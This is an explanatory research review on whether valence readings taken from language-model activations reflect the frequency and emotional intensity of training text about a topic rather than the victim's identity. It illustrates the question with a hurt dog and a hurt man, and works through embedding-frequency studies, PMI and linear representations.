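# Training-Data Frequency as a Confound in Language Models' Representations of Emotional Valence

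## The problem: strong feeling in the model, or strong feeling in its training text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, some of which carry information about emotional valence, or how positive or negative something is. Researchers can extract that information as a single score. They use these scores to study what a model prefers, how it responds to different victims of harm and, more speculatively, whether it has states that matter for its own sake. The scores can mislead because people write much more about some subjects than others, and with much more feeling about some, and both differences in the training text can affect the activations.

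A valence measurement might give a more negative number for "someone hurt the dog" than for "someone hurt the man". Frequency might explain the difference, because the web may hold so many texts about hurt pets that the model links such sentences with bad outcomes especially firmly, although crime reports, war news and thrillers are also full of hurt men. Or the amount of text may hardly matter, and the difference may come from its emotional intensity. Much writing about injured men is flat, as in police bulletins and football injury lists, while a person who writes about an injured dog is often its owner, or is furious with whoever hurt it. Or the model may represent the victim's identity itself, including what kind of being it is and its relationship to the speaker, for whom "the dog" is usually a particular dog at home. All three explanations could be true at once, and one difference between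 two numbers can't show how much each contributes.

### From training text to activations

A model starts out in pretraining. The developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the loss

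$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in the formula refers to good or bad. Feeling gets in because it helps prediction. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research at the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. In the same way, words of grief become likely after "the vet said there was nothing more she could do", and a model that has picked this up predicts better than one that has not.

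Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to answer as an assistant. Explanations based on the frequency or intensity of training text mostly concern pretraining, but post-training can change the readings too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion representations came from pretraining, while post-training changed how they activate, such as by making "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less active.

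Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. By the later layers, the vector at a word such as "dog" can hold information about the sentence up to that point. Researchers record the vector at a chosen layer and position. In conversations, they often choose the reply position, where the assistant is about to answer.

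### How researchers turn activations into a number

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest recipe for a valence direction is a difference in means: average the activations on a set of positive texts, average those on a set of negative texts, and subtract the second average from the first. Projection then measures how far a new activation $h$ lies along the direction $v$:

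$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With two dimensions instead of thousands, the dot product of a direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation (−2, 0.5) is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, a mildly negative reading.

A raw projection $p$ has no natural unit, so researchers often convert it to a z-score, $z = (p - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of projections over a reference set. A z-score of −2 is two standard deviations below that set's mean. The score therefore depends on which reference set is used. The sentences about the hurt dog and the hurt man would probably both score far below the mean of ordinary sentences about trains and weather, but either might score close to the mean of other sentences about injuries.

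Cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, compares the orientation of two vectors and ignores their length. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a direction separates two groups of texts. It equals the probability that a random text from one group projects higher on that direction than a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00 for a direction that separates naturally worded sentences about pain from controls.

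A high AUC shows that the two groups differ along the direction, but not what the difference is. If every negative text in a test took place in a hospital and every positive one on a beach, a direction that tracked only hospitals would score a perfect 1. The setting would then be a confound, a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a simple difference of means can absorb topic, writing style or length in this way, and that some imbalance can remain even after researchers balance their texts.

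Arousal, the intensity of a state, is a particularly awkward confound for valence. Rage is higher in arousal than quiet grief, though both are negative, and it shares its high arousal with the joy of a last-minute goal, which is positive. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats valence and arousal as separate continuous dimensions and tests whether both emerge as main axes in a model's representations. If a supposed valence direction has picked up some arousal because its negative examples were more agitated than its positive ones, an outraged post about a dog will score as more negative than a dry report about a man, even when the two events are equally bad.

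### Frequency, intensity and the topic baseline

Text frequency can mean the frequency of a word or of a topic, and the two can differ. The word "dog" appears in breed guides, kibble advertisements and hot dog recipes, none of which involve harm. The sentence "we said goodbye to Bella last night" is about pet loss but contains no word for an animal. Counting "dog" in a corpus is therefore a poor way to estimate how much of its text is about harm to pets.

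The emotional intensity of a topic is how strongly emotional the text about it tends to be, regardless of how much text there is. Imagine a corpus of a million documents, which readers rate on a scale from −5 to +5. Two hundred are about people buried by avalanches and average −4, while forty thousand are about printer cartridges and average −0.1. A model learns what tends to follow in a given context rather than adding up all the feeling in its corpus, so it learns to expect grim text after a mention of an avalanche. The cartridge texts give it little reason to expect emotional language, even though there are two hundred times as many of them. Frequency still affects how well the model learns the association, since two hundred documents may teach it only roughly and two might not teach it at all.

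A topic can thus acquire a topic baseline, the valence reading it gets because of the text it usually appears in, before anyone considers the particular event or victim. The identity effect is the part of a reading that depends on who is affected (the model, the user, a pet, a stranger) when the event and the wording stay fixed. As rough bookkeeping, and with the warning that a real model need not combine these things by addition, one can write a reading as

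$$r \approx b_{\text{topic}} + e_{\text{event}} + i_{\text{victim}} + w_{\text{wording}}$$

Replacing "dog" with "man" leaves the event and the rest of the wording alone. It changes the victim, but it also changes the topic, so that

$$r_{\text{dog}} - r_{\text{man}} \approx (b_{\text{dog}} - b_{\text{man}}) + (i_{\text{dog}} - i_{\text{man}})$$

The measurement supplies only the left-hand side. Any split between the two brackets on the right will fit it equally well.

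The choice of topic also matters. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found that in GloVe, dogs and cats are close to words such as "cute" and "love", while farmed animals are closer to "ugly" and "hate". GloVe is a set of static word embeddings, which means each word has one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. If dogs in general have a positive baseline in a language model too, that baseline should make "someone hurt the dog" read as less bad, which is the opposite of the effect to be explained. The suspected confound is the narrower topic of hurt dogs, and subtracting the reading for dogs in general does not remove it.

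An identity effect for dogs should generalize to more kinds of harm than a baseline for "hurt dogs", even though the two could seem to be the same thing if a model learned everything it has about dogs from text. A representation of the dog as a victim should affect readings even for harms that people hardly ever write about, such as someone pouring cold tea over the dog, whereas a link to the usual stories of cruelty and loss should weaken as the event becomes less like those stories.

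### What depends on the answer

The difference matters in practice when, for example, researchers interpret a model's preferences. In its system card (the test report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned the model's choices between pairs of tasks into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compared them with readings of emotion representations. The "awestruck" reading correlated with the ratings at +0.50 and the "indifferent" reading at −0.61. One of the highest-rated tasks was a request from a worried owner who wanted help with an 11-year-old dog's abnormal bloodwork before calling the vet back. The dog may be incidental to the high rating, because the request is also personal, urgent and practical, and the card lists high-stakes personal dilemmas among the model's favourite tasks.

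Studying how models treat victims raises a similar difficulty, because what models write about their choices often explains little. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals on a farm. GPT-5.6 Terra spared the most animals, but in roughly 940 messages about obstacles it never used the words "moral" or "welfare" and wrote instead about keeping routes clear. Activations might help explain such choices, but only if the reading for a duck or a pig reflects its status as a victim rather than the tone in which people usually write about ducks and pigs.

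The confound also matters for the welfare of the models themselves. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) name the capacity for valenced mental states as perhaps the most prominent candidate for what would make a model a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. If a strongly negative reading when a user mentions a dead dog is a topic baseline, it reflects the tone of pet-loss forums and gives no separate evidence that anything is going badly for the model.

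Even if a reading comes from text statistics, it may reflect a representation that the model uses. For example, a language model learns its representation of Paris from text and uses it to answer questions about Paris. Researchers usually test what a representation does by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream and observing what changes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used steering to shift Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences between activities.

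Berg and Kaiser went further and ruled out the visible text as the cause. Their models first wrote passages about two "zones" with meaningless labels. The experimenters then had each model process the same passages again, adding a valence direction only during the turns about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The choice shifted with the strength of the steering, although every visible word was the same. The effect was robust in five of seven models. In the one model family whose training they could follow in stages, it was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. So a valence representation can guide choices, and it may begin to do so later in training than it forms. These results don't rule out a topic confound, because a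 direction that mixed valence with topic could also change choices, and steering alone would not reveal the mixture.

### Pets in text and in readers' reactions

Some evidence suggests that English text treats pets as special, though not clearly more special than people. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) compared animal words in seven sets of word embeddings, built from sources that included web pages, news, tweets, film scripts, books and conversation. They measured how much closer each animal was to words of concern ("care", "sympathy") than to words of indifference. Companion animals (cats, dogs and horses) scored 0.42 standard deviations above food animals and 0.79 above appealing wild animals such as dolphins. Humans scored 0.26 above companion animals, but this difference was not reliable (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.70). On words of value,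 such as "precious" and "important", humans scored clearly higher than companion animals. These associations give reason to expect a gap between a hurt dog and a hurt pig, but much less reason to expect one between a hurt dog and a hurt man. However, closeness to "care" does not directly measure how intensely people write about injuries.

Readers' reactions are more direct evidence about the dog and the man. For *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?* (2017), Levin, Arluke and Irvine gave 256 undergraduates a fictitious news report of a brutal beating and asked how much empathy they felt. The victim was a child, an adult human, a puppy or an adult dog, and the stories were otherwise identical, according to UPI's *people have more empathy for puppies dogs than adult humans* (2013). The students felt more empathy for the child, the puppy and the adult dog than for the adult human.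 The victim's age affected empathy for humans but not for dogs, and species had no significant overall effect.

Here the victim's identity changes people's reactions while the event and wording stay fixed. This also suggests why text about hurt dogs might be intense, since people who react this way presumably write this way. Intensity and identity are therefore already entangled in the training text, where the feeling may itself come from how writers regard the victim. It is still unclear whether a model retains that feeling as a tone attached to familiar stories or as something it represents about the victim.

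No published study has measured both the pet-harm text in a corpus and the matching activations in a model trained on it. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) comes close in subject matter. It varies the wording of training text about animal welfare, including how graphically the text describes injuries, but it measures the stance a model takes on 50 two-way choices, not the model's activations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) comes close in method. It counts how often pairs of terms occur together in the training batches of OLMo, an open model, and relates the counts to the representations that form inside it, but those representations concern facts, not emotions. Any explanation of the number a model gives the hurt dog therefore has to be an inference from results on different models and different text.

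## How often a word appears changes where the model places it

The word "dog" appears far more often in a model's training data than "axolotl", and this alone makes their vectors differ, regardless of what people write about either animal. Researchers have documented such effects since the days of static word embeddings. They have mostly studied how frequency affects the measured similarity between words and how well models encode facts, so their results may not carry over directly to emotional valence.

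### How frequency gets into a vector

A transformer has one vector, or embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and these vectors are random before training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) explain in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* that the training loss can correct a token's vector only when the token appears in the current batch, the text the model processes before each weight update. If "dog" appears in every batch and "axolotl" in one batch out of a thousand, then after a million batches "dog" has had a million corrections and "axolotl" a thousand, so the vector for "axolotl" may still partly reflect its random starting values.

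Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights a little at every step, can widen the gap. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay rate $\lambda$, each step changes the embedding $e_w$ of word $w$ to

$$e_w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e_w - \eta\, g_w$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient, the correction that comes from the loss. When the word is absent from the batch, $g_w$ is zero and only the shrinking is left. The literature review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions a 2024 finding that weight decay hits rare tokens disproportionately, and that the overall training loss gives no sign of it.

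Frequent words also appear in more varied contexts. "Dog" appears in text about leashes, hot dogs, sled races and liability law, so training updates push its vector in many directions, and the later layers have to learn to adjust the vector to the sentence. If "axolotl" appears mostly in aquarium guides in the training data, a vector that suits those guides is good enough.

The pressure to predict the next word leaves a more direct mark. At the output end, the model has a vector $u_w$ for each token, and it scores the token by the dot product of $u_w$ with the current activation $h$. The probability of the token is

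$$p(w \mid h) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h)}$$

Imagine text in which the context gives no clue to the next word. The best available prediction is then always the same: each word gets its overall frequency $f_w$. To produce that prediction from a constant activation $\bar h$, the vectors must satisfy

$$u_w \cdot \bar h = \log f_w + C$$

with the same constant $C$ for every word. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens and "hedgehog" one in a million, the score for "the" has to be higher by $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. The word's frequency is now part of its vector, as the distance the vector extends along $\bar h$. Real text gives much better clues than this, but frequency is still the sensible guess wherever the clues are weak.

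A model can also keep some information about word frequency outside the word vectors. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) examined BERT and GPT-2, two older transformers, and removed a single bias term near the output (a fixed vector the model adds regardless of the input). The models then gave rare words more probability and common words less. The larger versions relied less on this term.

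Whether a model keeps a piece of information depends on how useful it is as well as how often it appears. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) derives a law of "commonness times usefulness" for a simplified setting, where next-token training preferentially preserves directions that are both common in the data and helpful for prediction. A rare topic that helps a lot in predicting the next words can therefore be preserved as strongly as a common topic that helps little. Bad news from a vet is probably such a rare topic.

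Papadimitriou and Prince tracked how word vectors changed during training, using 153 published checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B that span the whole of training. Similarities between the vectors came to match human judgements of similarity early, within about 10,000 steps. Frequent words reached their final arrangement sooner than rare ones, which kept some of the accidental relationships from the random start. Words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together even after the measures of meaning had levelled off.

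Models also seem to learn a direction for frequency itself. *LLMs universally learn a feature representing token frequency*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports one in a range of language models. Its author had to estimate most of the frequencies from a substitute corpus, so also trained two small models on the works of Shakespeare, where exact counts were possible, and found the highest correlation in those. A valence direction that overlapped with this frequency direction would partly reflect frequency as well as valence.

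### Text with the meaning removed

Shuffling the words of a text destroys its meaning but keeps the word counts, which isolates the effect of frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly shuffled the 1.2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, so that "dog" was no more likely to appear near "leash" than near "senate". They then trained static word embeddings on the shuffled text using word2vec, GloVe and FastText. Common words were highly similar to one another, although nothing in the text connected them. If frequency had no effect, the average similarity of two words would have been the same whether they were common or rare. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings.

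The two dimensions along which the word2vec vectors differed most were strongly associated with frequency on ordinary Wikipedia, and even more strongly on the shuffled version. The researchers also recorded training pass by pass, and the results fit the account of updates above. After one pass, the rare words had probably hardly moved, and the frequency pattern became more prominent with each further pass.

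Valentini and colleagues then showed what this can do to a measurement. A common way to score the gender association of a word $x$ is

$$\cos(x, \text{she}) - \cos(x, \text{he})$$

Researchers randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while the count of "she" stayed almost unchanged at a few million. Random deletion makes "he" rarer without changing the sort of sentence it appears in. Yet in GloVe, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess". Scores for wealth and ethnicity shifted in much the same way. A valence score that subtracts a word's closeness to "bad" from its closeness to "good" has the same structure, so word frequency could distort it too.

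Frequency also shapes embeddings in transformers, even though they have many more layers than static embedding models in which to correct such distortions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in transformers with 300 million parameters, using numbers. Language models' embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which looks like knowledge of even numbers and last digits. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs. For example, "In 1 July there are 31 days" might become "in 40 July there are 7 days". The patterns survived almost unchanged, because the raw frequencies of numbers already have them. But a linear classifier could no longer tell from an embedding whether a number was even or what its last digit was. It had done both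 well with the original text (96% and 85% on a scale where 0 is chance).

So frequency can still produce a pattern in a transformer that resembles understanding, but the part of the pattern that a simple classifier can use came from the contexts in which numbers appear. This is mildly reassuring for valence directions, which researchers find with the same kind of linear method and usually test on how well they separate good from bad. A direction that passes such a test probably encodes more than frequency, though it may encode frequency too.

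### The same word in many sentences

BERT, a transformer Google introduced in 2018, gives a word a different vector in each sentence, whereas a static embedding gives it the same vector everywhere. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, measured how widely a word's BERT vectors spread. For each of 500 words, they took ten sentences containing the word and computed the radius of the smallest sphere that held all ten vectors. The radius grew with the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training text (r = 0.63).

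They also trained simple classifiers, covering 24,000 words in total, to recognise a word from one of its vectors. The classifiers were wrong 3% of the time for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, and 40% of the time for words that occurred more than 10 million times. Frequent words also tend to have many meanings, which itself makes a word harder to recognise. But country names differed too, even though they mostly have a single meaning. The spheres for African countries had on average 85% of the radius of those for North American countries, and BERT separated the African names less well from one another.

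The Pythia and BERT results are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. In Pythia's embedding table, a rare word's starting vector has settled less by the end of training than a common word's. In BERT, the vectors that the model computes for a rare word vary less from one sentence to the next.

In a follow-up, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether larger clouds distort measurements. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in different ones (a person carries camping gear, while a sound carries over water). More frequent words had lower cosine similarity between their two vectors, even when the meaning was the same and the number of dictionary senses was held constant. For the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, human judges said the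 meaning was the same in 54% of cases, while a cutoff on cosine similarity classified 25% as the same. There seems to be no easy correction, since adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings raised the variance it explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

Their explanation is that if a frequent word's vectors spread over a larger region, more of them lie at a wide angle to any given comparison vector. Some valence measurements use cosine similarity to a valence direction, so they might understate a common word's valence for purely geometric reasons. This would make the hurt dog look less bad than it should. Nobody appears to have tested this on valence in a current model.

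### How much text a linear representation needs

The work on similarity shows that frequency changes where a word's vector lies. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith, Wiegreffe and Elazar, studies how much text a model needs before it encodes a relationship in a simple, linear form, which is closer to how a valence direction is constructed. The relationships are facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", with a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris).

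OLMo's developers published its training data, Dolma, and the order in which the model saw it. Merullo and colleagues could therefore search the training batches for sequences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, and they counted each one as a probable mention of that fact. They could count mentions up to any point in training and compare a partly trained model with the text it had seen by then. For a second model, GPT-J, they used counts from its training corpus, the Pile.

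To measure the quality of a representation, they used a method called linear relational embedding. Let $s$ be the activation at the subject in a middle layer, and $o$ the activation near the output from which the model predicts the object. The layers in between compute some complicated function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. For some relations a straight-line formula comes close to it:

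$$F(s, c) \approx W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ describes how $o$ changes in response to small changes in $s$, averaged over a handful of examples of the relation, and $b$ is the average remainder. Two scores then show how good the formula is. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula and the model give the same top answer. Causality involves running the formula backwards. To make the model treat France as if it were Italy, one computes the change

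$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o_{\text{Rome}} - o_{\text{Paris}})$$

where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$, adds it to the activation for France, and checks whether the model now answers "Rome". A relation can score well on faithfulness if the formula merely imitates the model's answers. A high causality score is better evidence that the formula captures something the model uses.

The more often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, the better its linear representation was (r = 0.82). Good representations seemed to form consistently above a threshold, which the paper's abstract puts at about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, so the smaller models needed more. Some relations also formed good representations below the threshold. It made no difference whether the co-occurrences came early or late in training.

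Merullo and colleagues then trained a regression model to estimate how often a term had occurred in a language model's training text, using measurements of linear representation quality in the trained model. Its error stayed low when they applied it to another language model with a different corpus, as between OLMo and GPT-J, so it could be useful for commercial models whose training text is secret. It was much less accurate at estimating how often two terms had occurred together. This limits its use for the pet question, which depends on how often "dog" occurs with words for injury and cruelty.

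The correlation doesn't prove that frequency causes linear representations, and the paper doesn't claim it does. Facts that people mention often may also be simpler or more regular. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang et al., 2026) provides causal evidence for a related effect in behaviour. The researchers trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. This phase was much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared in the text. Even without that change, the effect faded later in training, but the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. A similar early phase appeared in OLMo-2 32B. At the first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor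 of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

The thresholds may not apply to feelings. For commonsense relations, such as the typical colour of a fruit, Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, and a model can learn it from many indirect hints. The association between a hurt dog and grief is probably more like the banana's colour than a fact about Paris, since it has no single right answer and a text can convey it without using any particular word.

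Two further results suggest that simple counts leave much unexplained. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracked when a multilingual model first translated each word correctly. The word's frequency, its translation's frequency and their co-occurrence together explained 8.7% of the variation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that related words keep their arrangement even when their co-occurrence counts are heavily disturbed, and attributed this to the many words that collectively support the arrangement. Similarly, a model trained on little text about hurt ferrets could draw on what it learned about hurt cats, rabbits and dogs.

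### Rare names and unpleasant words

A few studies have compared frequency directly with something like valence. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) tested 3,757 American first names in four transformers (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet). They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor" and replaced it with each of the other names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". Researchers use the same type of swap to compare victims, changing only the name.

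Wolfe and Caliskan found that the vectors of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence than those of common names. In every model and layer they reported, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and the average similarity of its vectors across sentences was between −0.52 and −0.76. They interpreted this as overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in which those names appeared in training. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) later reported a bug in a second measurement, which compared layers, so that measurement no longer supports the interpretation. The result about sentences doesn't depend on that measurement.

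For pleasantness, they scored each name by its average cosine similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant words, divided by the standard deviation of the similarities. They did this with two sets of word lists, one long and one short, and correlated the scores with frequency among names that mostly belong to Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans. A positive number means that more frequent names were closer to pleasant words:

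| Model | 25-word lists | 8-word lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.492 | −0.021 |
| GPT-2 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| T5 | 0.020 | 0.229 |
| XLNet | −0.139 | 0.020 |

In BERT, the correlation is large with the long word lists but disappears with the short ones. The paper's abstract reports the long-list result. In GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current language models do, there is no correlation with either set of lists. A real and general link between rarity and unpleasantness should not depend so much on which words are in the lists.

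Static embeddings provide a clearer case, in which a score meant to detect hostility in tweets mostly measured how rare Black names were. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they adjusted a word2vec model to the local tweets and measured how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were. The scores correlated with residents' results on a test of implicit racial bias (0.23), and controlling for poverty, education, population and region barely changed the correlation (0.22). Controlling for how often Black names appeared in the local tweets reduced it to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The same happened with all four of their other measures, including segregation and racial resentment.

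Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and static embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Rare words therefore end up near negative words, even if nobody has written anything bad about them.

### What this means for a negative reading

If the same artifact exists in current language models, it would make rare subjects look worse and common subjects look better. It would therefore make the reading for hurt dogs milder, since the web contains so many texts about them. This is the opposite of the suspicion about pets, which is that so much text makes the reading especially negative.

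Frequency could still make a reading more negative indirectly, through how well the model has learned an association. As a rough sketch, let $a$ be the feeling that texts about a topic usually convey, and let $c(f)$, between 0 and 1, be how completely the model has picked it up after $f$ examples. Then

$$r \approx c(f) \cdot a$$

Suppose texts about hurt ferrets and hurt dogs are equally sad, with $a = -2$, but the model has learned the first association halfway ($c = 0.5$) and the second almost fully ($c = 0.95$). The readings, $ca$, are −1.0 for ferrets and −1.9 for dogs, and they differ only because of the amount of text. If texts about happy ferrets and happy dogs both have $a = +2$, and the amounts of text are the same as before, the readings are +1.0 and +1.9. More text therefore moves a reading further from zero, whether the topic is sad or pleasant. An unusually negative reading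 for hurt dogs, without an unusually positive one for happy dogs, would be evidence against this frequency explanation.

The factor $c(f)$ also has a limit. In the work on facts, a few thousand co-occurrences were enough for a dependable linear representation. Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China in OLMo-2's training text and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Nobody has published a count for hurt dogs or hurt men, but a large web corpus very probably has enough of both to teach a model that these are bad events. A difference in frequency is therefore a poor explanation for a gap between a dog and a man, though it could plausibly explain one between a dog and a ferret.

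In the older models that Wolfe and Caliskan studied, a rare name's vector changed less with the sentence around it than a common name's did. If current models are similar, the reading for an axolotl might change less than the reading for a dog when someone hurts the animal instead of feeding it. A researcher who compared the two could conclude that the model cares less about axolotls, when it had only learned less about how the word is used in sentences.

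## How emotionally intense text gives a topic its baseline

A language model learns the valence of a neutral word such as "leash" from the words people write near it, without being told which words are pleasant. If many posts that mention leashes are about dogs that slipped them and never came home, the model will learn to predict bad news after the word.

### Counting emotional neighbours

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how closely two words go together. For a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$,

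$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of paragraphs that contain $w$, and $p(w,c)$ is the share that contain both words. If the words have nothing to do with each other, the PMI is 0. Each additional point means that they appear together twice as often, relative to chance.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million paragraphs, 1,000 contain "heartbroken" and 2,000 contain "cruel". The table compares the counts expected by chance with observed counts, which are also invented.

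| Word | Paragraphs | With "heartbroken" (chance / actual) | PMI | With "cruel" (chance / actual) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10,000 | 10 / 40 | 2 | 20 / 40 | 1 |
| cow | 2,000 | 2 / 1 | −1 | 4 / 16 | 2 |
| man | 40,000 | 40 / 40 | 0 | 80 / 160 | 1 |

"Dog" and "man" each appear with "heartbroken" in 40 paragraphs. This is four times the number expected by chance for "dog", but no more than chance for "man", because "man" is a much more common word. PMI is unstable for rare pairs. One more paragraph containing both "cow" and "heartbroken" would raise that pair's PMI from −1 to 0. PMI also doesn't capture who did what, since "cruel" may appear near "man" because the man was cruel, and near "dog" because somebody was cruel to it.

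The amount of text about a topic hardly affects these associations. Suppose the corpus gains 10,000 more paragraphs about dogs, and 40 of them contain "heartbroken", as before. The PMI of "dog" and "heartbroken" falls from 2.00 to 1.96, only because "heartbroken" is now slightly more common in the corpus as a whole. But if the number of dog paragraphs stays at 10,000 and 80 of them contain "heartbroken" instead of 40, the PMI rises to 2.94.

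The same arithmetic applies to the narrower topic of injuries. Suppose that 200 of the original dog paragraphs and 4,000 of the man paragraphs describe an injury, and that "heartbroken" appears in 20 paragraphs in each group. The word then appears in 10% of the paragraphs about hurt dogs but only 0.5% of those about hurt men, which gives PMIs of 6.6 and 2.3. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one between "dog" and "man" overall, so hurt dogs can have a very negative baseline even if dogs in general do not.

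Language models don't compute PMI, but next-word prediction pushes them towards something close to it. Take again the constant activation $\bar h$ that makes a model predict every word at its overall frequency. Now suppose the context gives a single clue, that the text is about a dog, and call the resulting activation $h_{\text{dog}}$. To predict correctly, the model has to change the probability of each next word $c$ from $p(c)$ to $p(c \mid \text{dog})$, which requires

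$$u_c \cdot (h_{\text{dog}} - \bar h) = \ln \frac{p(c \mid \text{dog})}{p(c)} + C$$

with the same constant $C$ for every word. The logarithm is the PMI again, in natural units and for the next word only. Subtracting the equation for "delighted" from the one for "heartbroken" removes $C$:

$$(u_{\text{heartbroken}} - u_{\text{delighted}}) \cdot (h_{\text{dog}} - \bar h) = \text{PMI}(\text{dog}, \text{heartbroken}) - \text{PMI}(\text{dog}, \text{delighted})$$

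The left-hand side is how far mentioning a dog moves the activation along a direction from a pleasant word to an unpleasant one. If the PMI is 2 points for "heartbroken" and 0 for "delighted", the shift is $2 \ln 2$, or about 1.4. A model that predicts well should therefore have topic baselines, whether or not it also represents dogs as victims. Real contexts contain many clues, and the equation holds only near the output, where the model scores words.

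### GPT-2 and BERT against human ratings

Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words for valence, and researchers can compare these ratings with a model's vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) did this in *VAST* for the 12-layer version of GPT-2. They scored each word as they had scored first names, by its closeness to pleasant words minus its closeness to unpleasant ones, and correlated the scores with the human ratings.

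They placed each word in four contexts: the nearly empty "This is", a random Reddit comment that contained the word, a template that matched the word's valence, and a template that clashed with it. For "funeral", a clashing template would be "It is very pleasant to think of". The correlations below are for 399 words, most of them very pleasant or very unpleasant, which probably makes high correlations easier to reach.

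| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 (last) | Layer 12 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching template | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| "This is" | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Random comment | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Clashing template | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

In layer 8, the correlations for "This is", the random comments and the clashing templates were within 0.01 of one another, so the vector there mostly reflected the word itself. By layer 11, the context had changed the vector. This suggests that in the sentence "someone hurt the dog", a reading taken at "dog" in a middle layer may mostly reflect the word "dog", while a reading from a later layer also reflects that the dog was hurt.

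Wolfe and Caliskan took the result for random comments to mean that words naturally occur in contexts that share their valence. This would directly support the idea that words get their valence from their neighbours. But the result may also occur because a random comment contains too little feeling to change the word's vector much.

The low values in the last layer are mostly an artifact of the measurement. Eight of the 768 numbers in each vector made up more than 80% of its length and dominated the cosine similarities. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average vector and removing the eight directions along which the vectors varied most. Those directions seem to carry grammatical information that helps predict the next word. Without such a correction, a researcher comparing the last layer's representations of a dog and a man could miss a real difference in valence.

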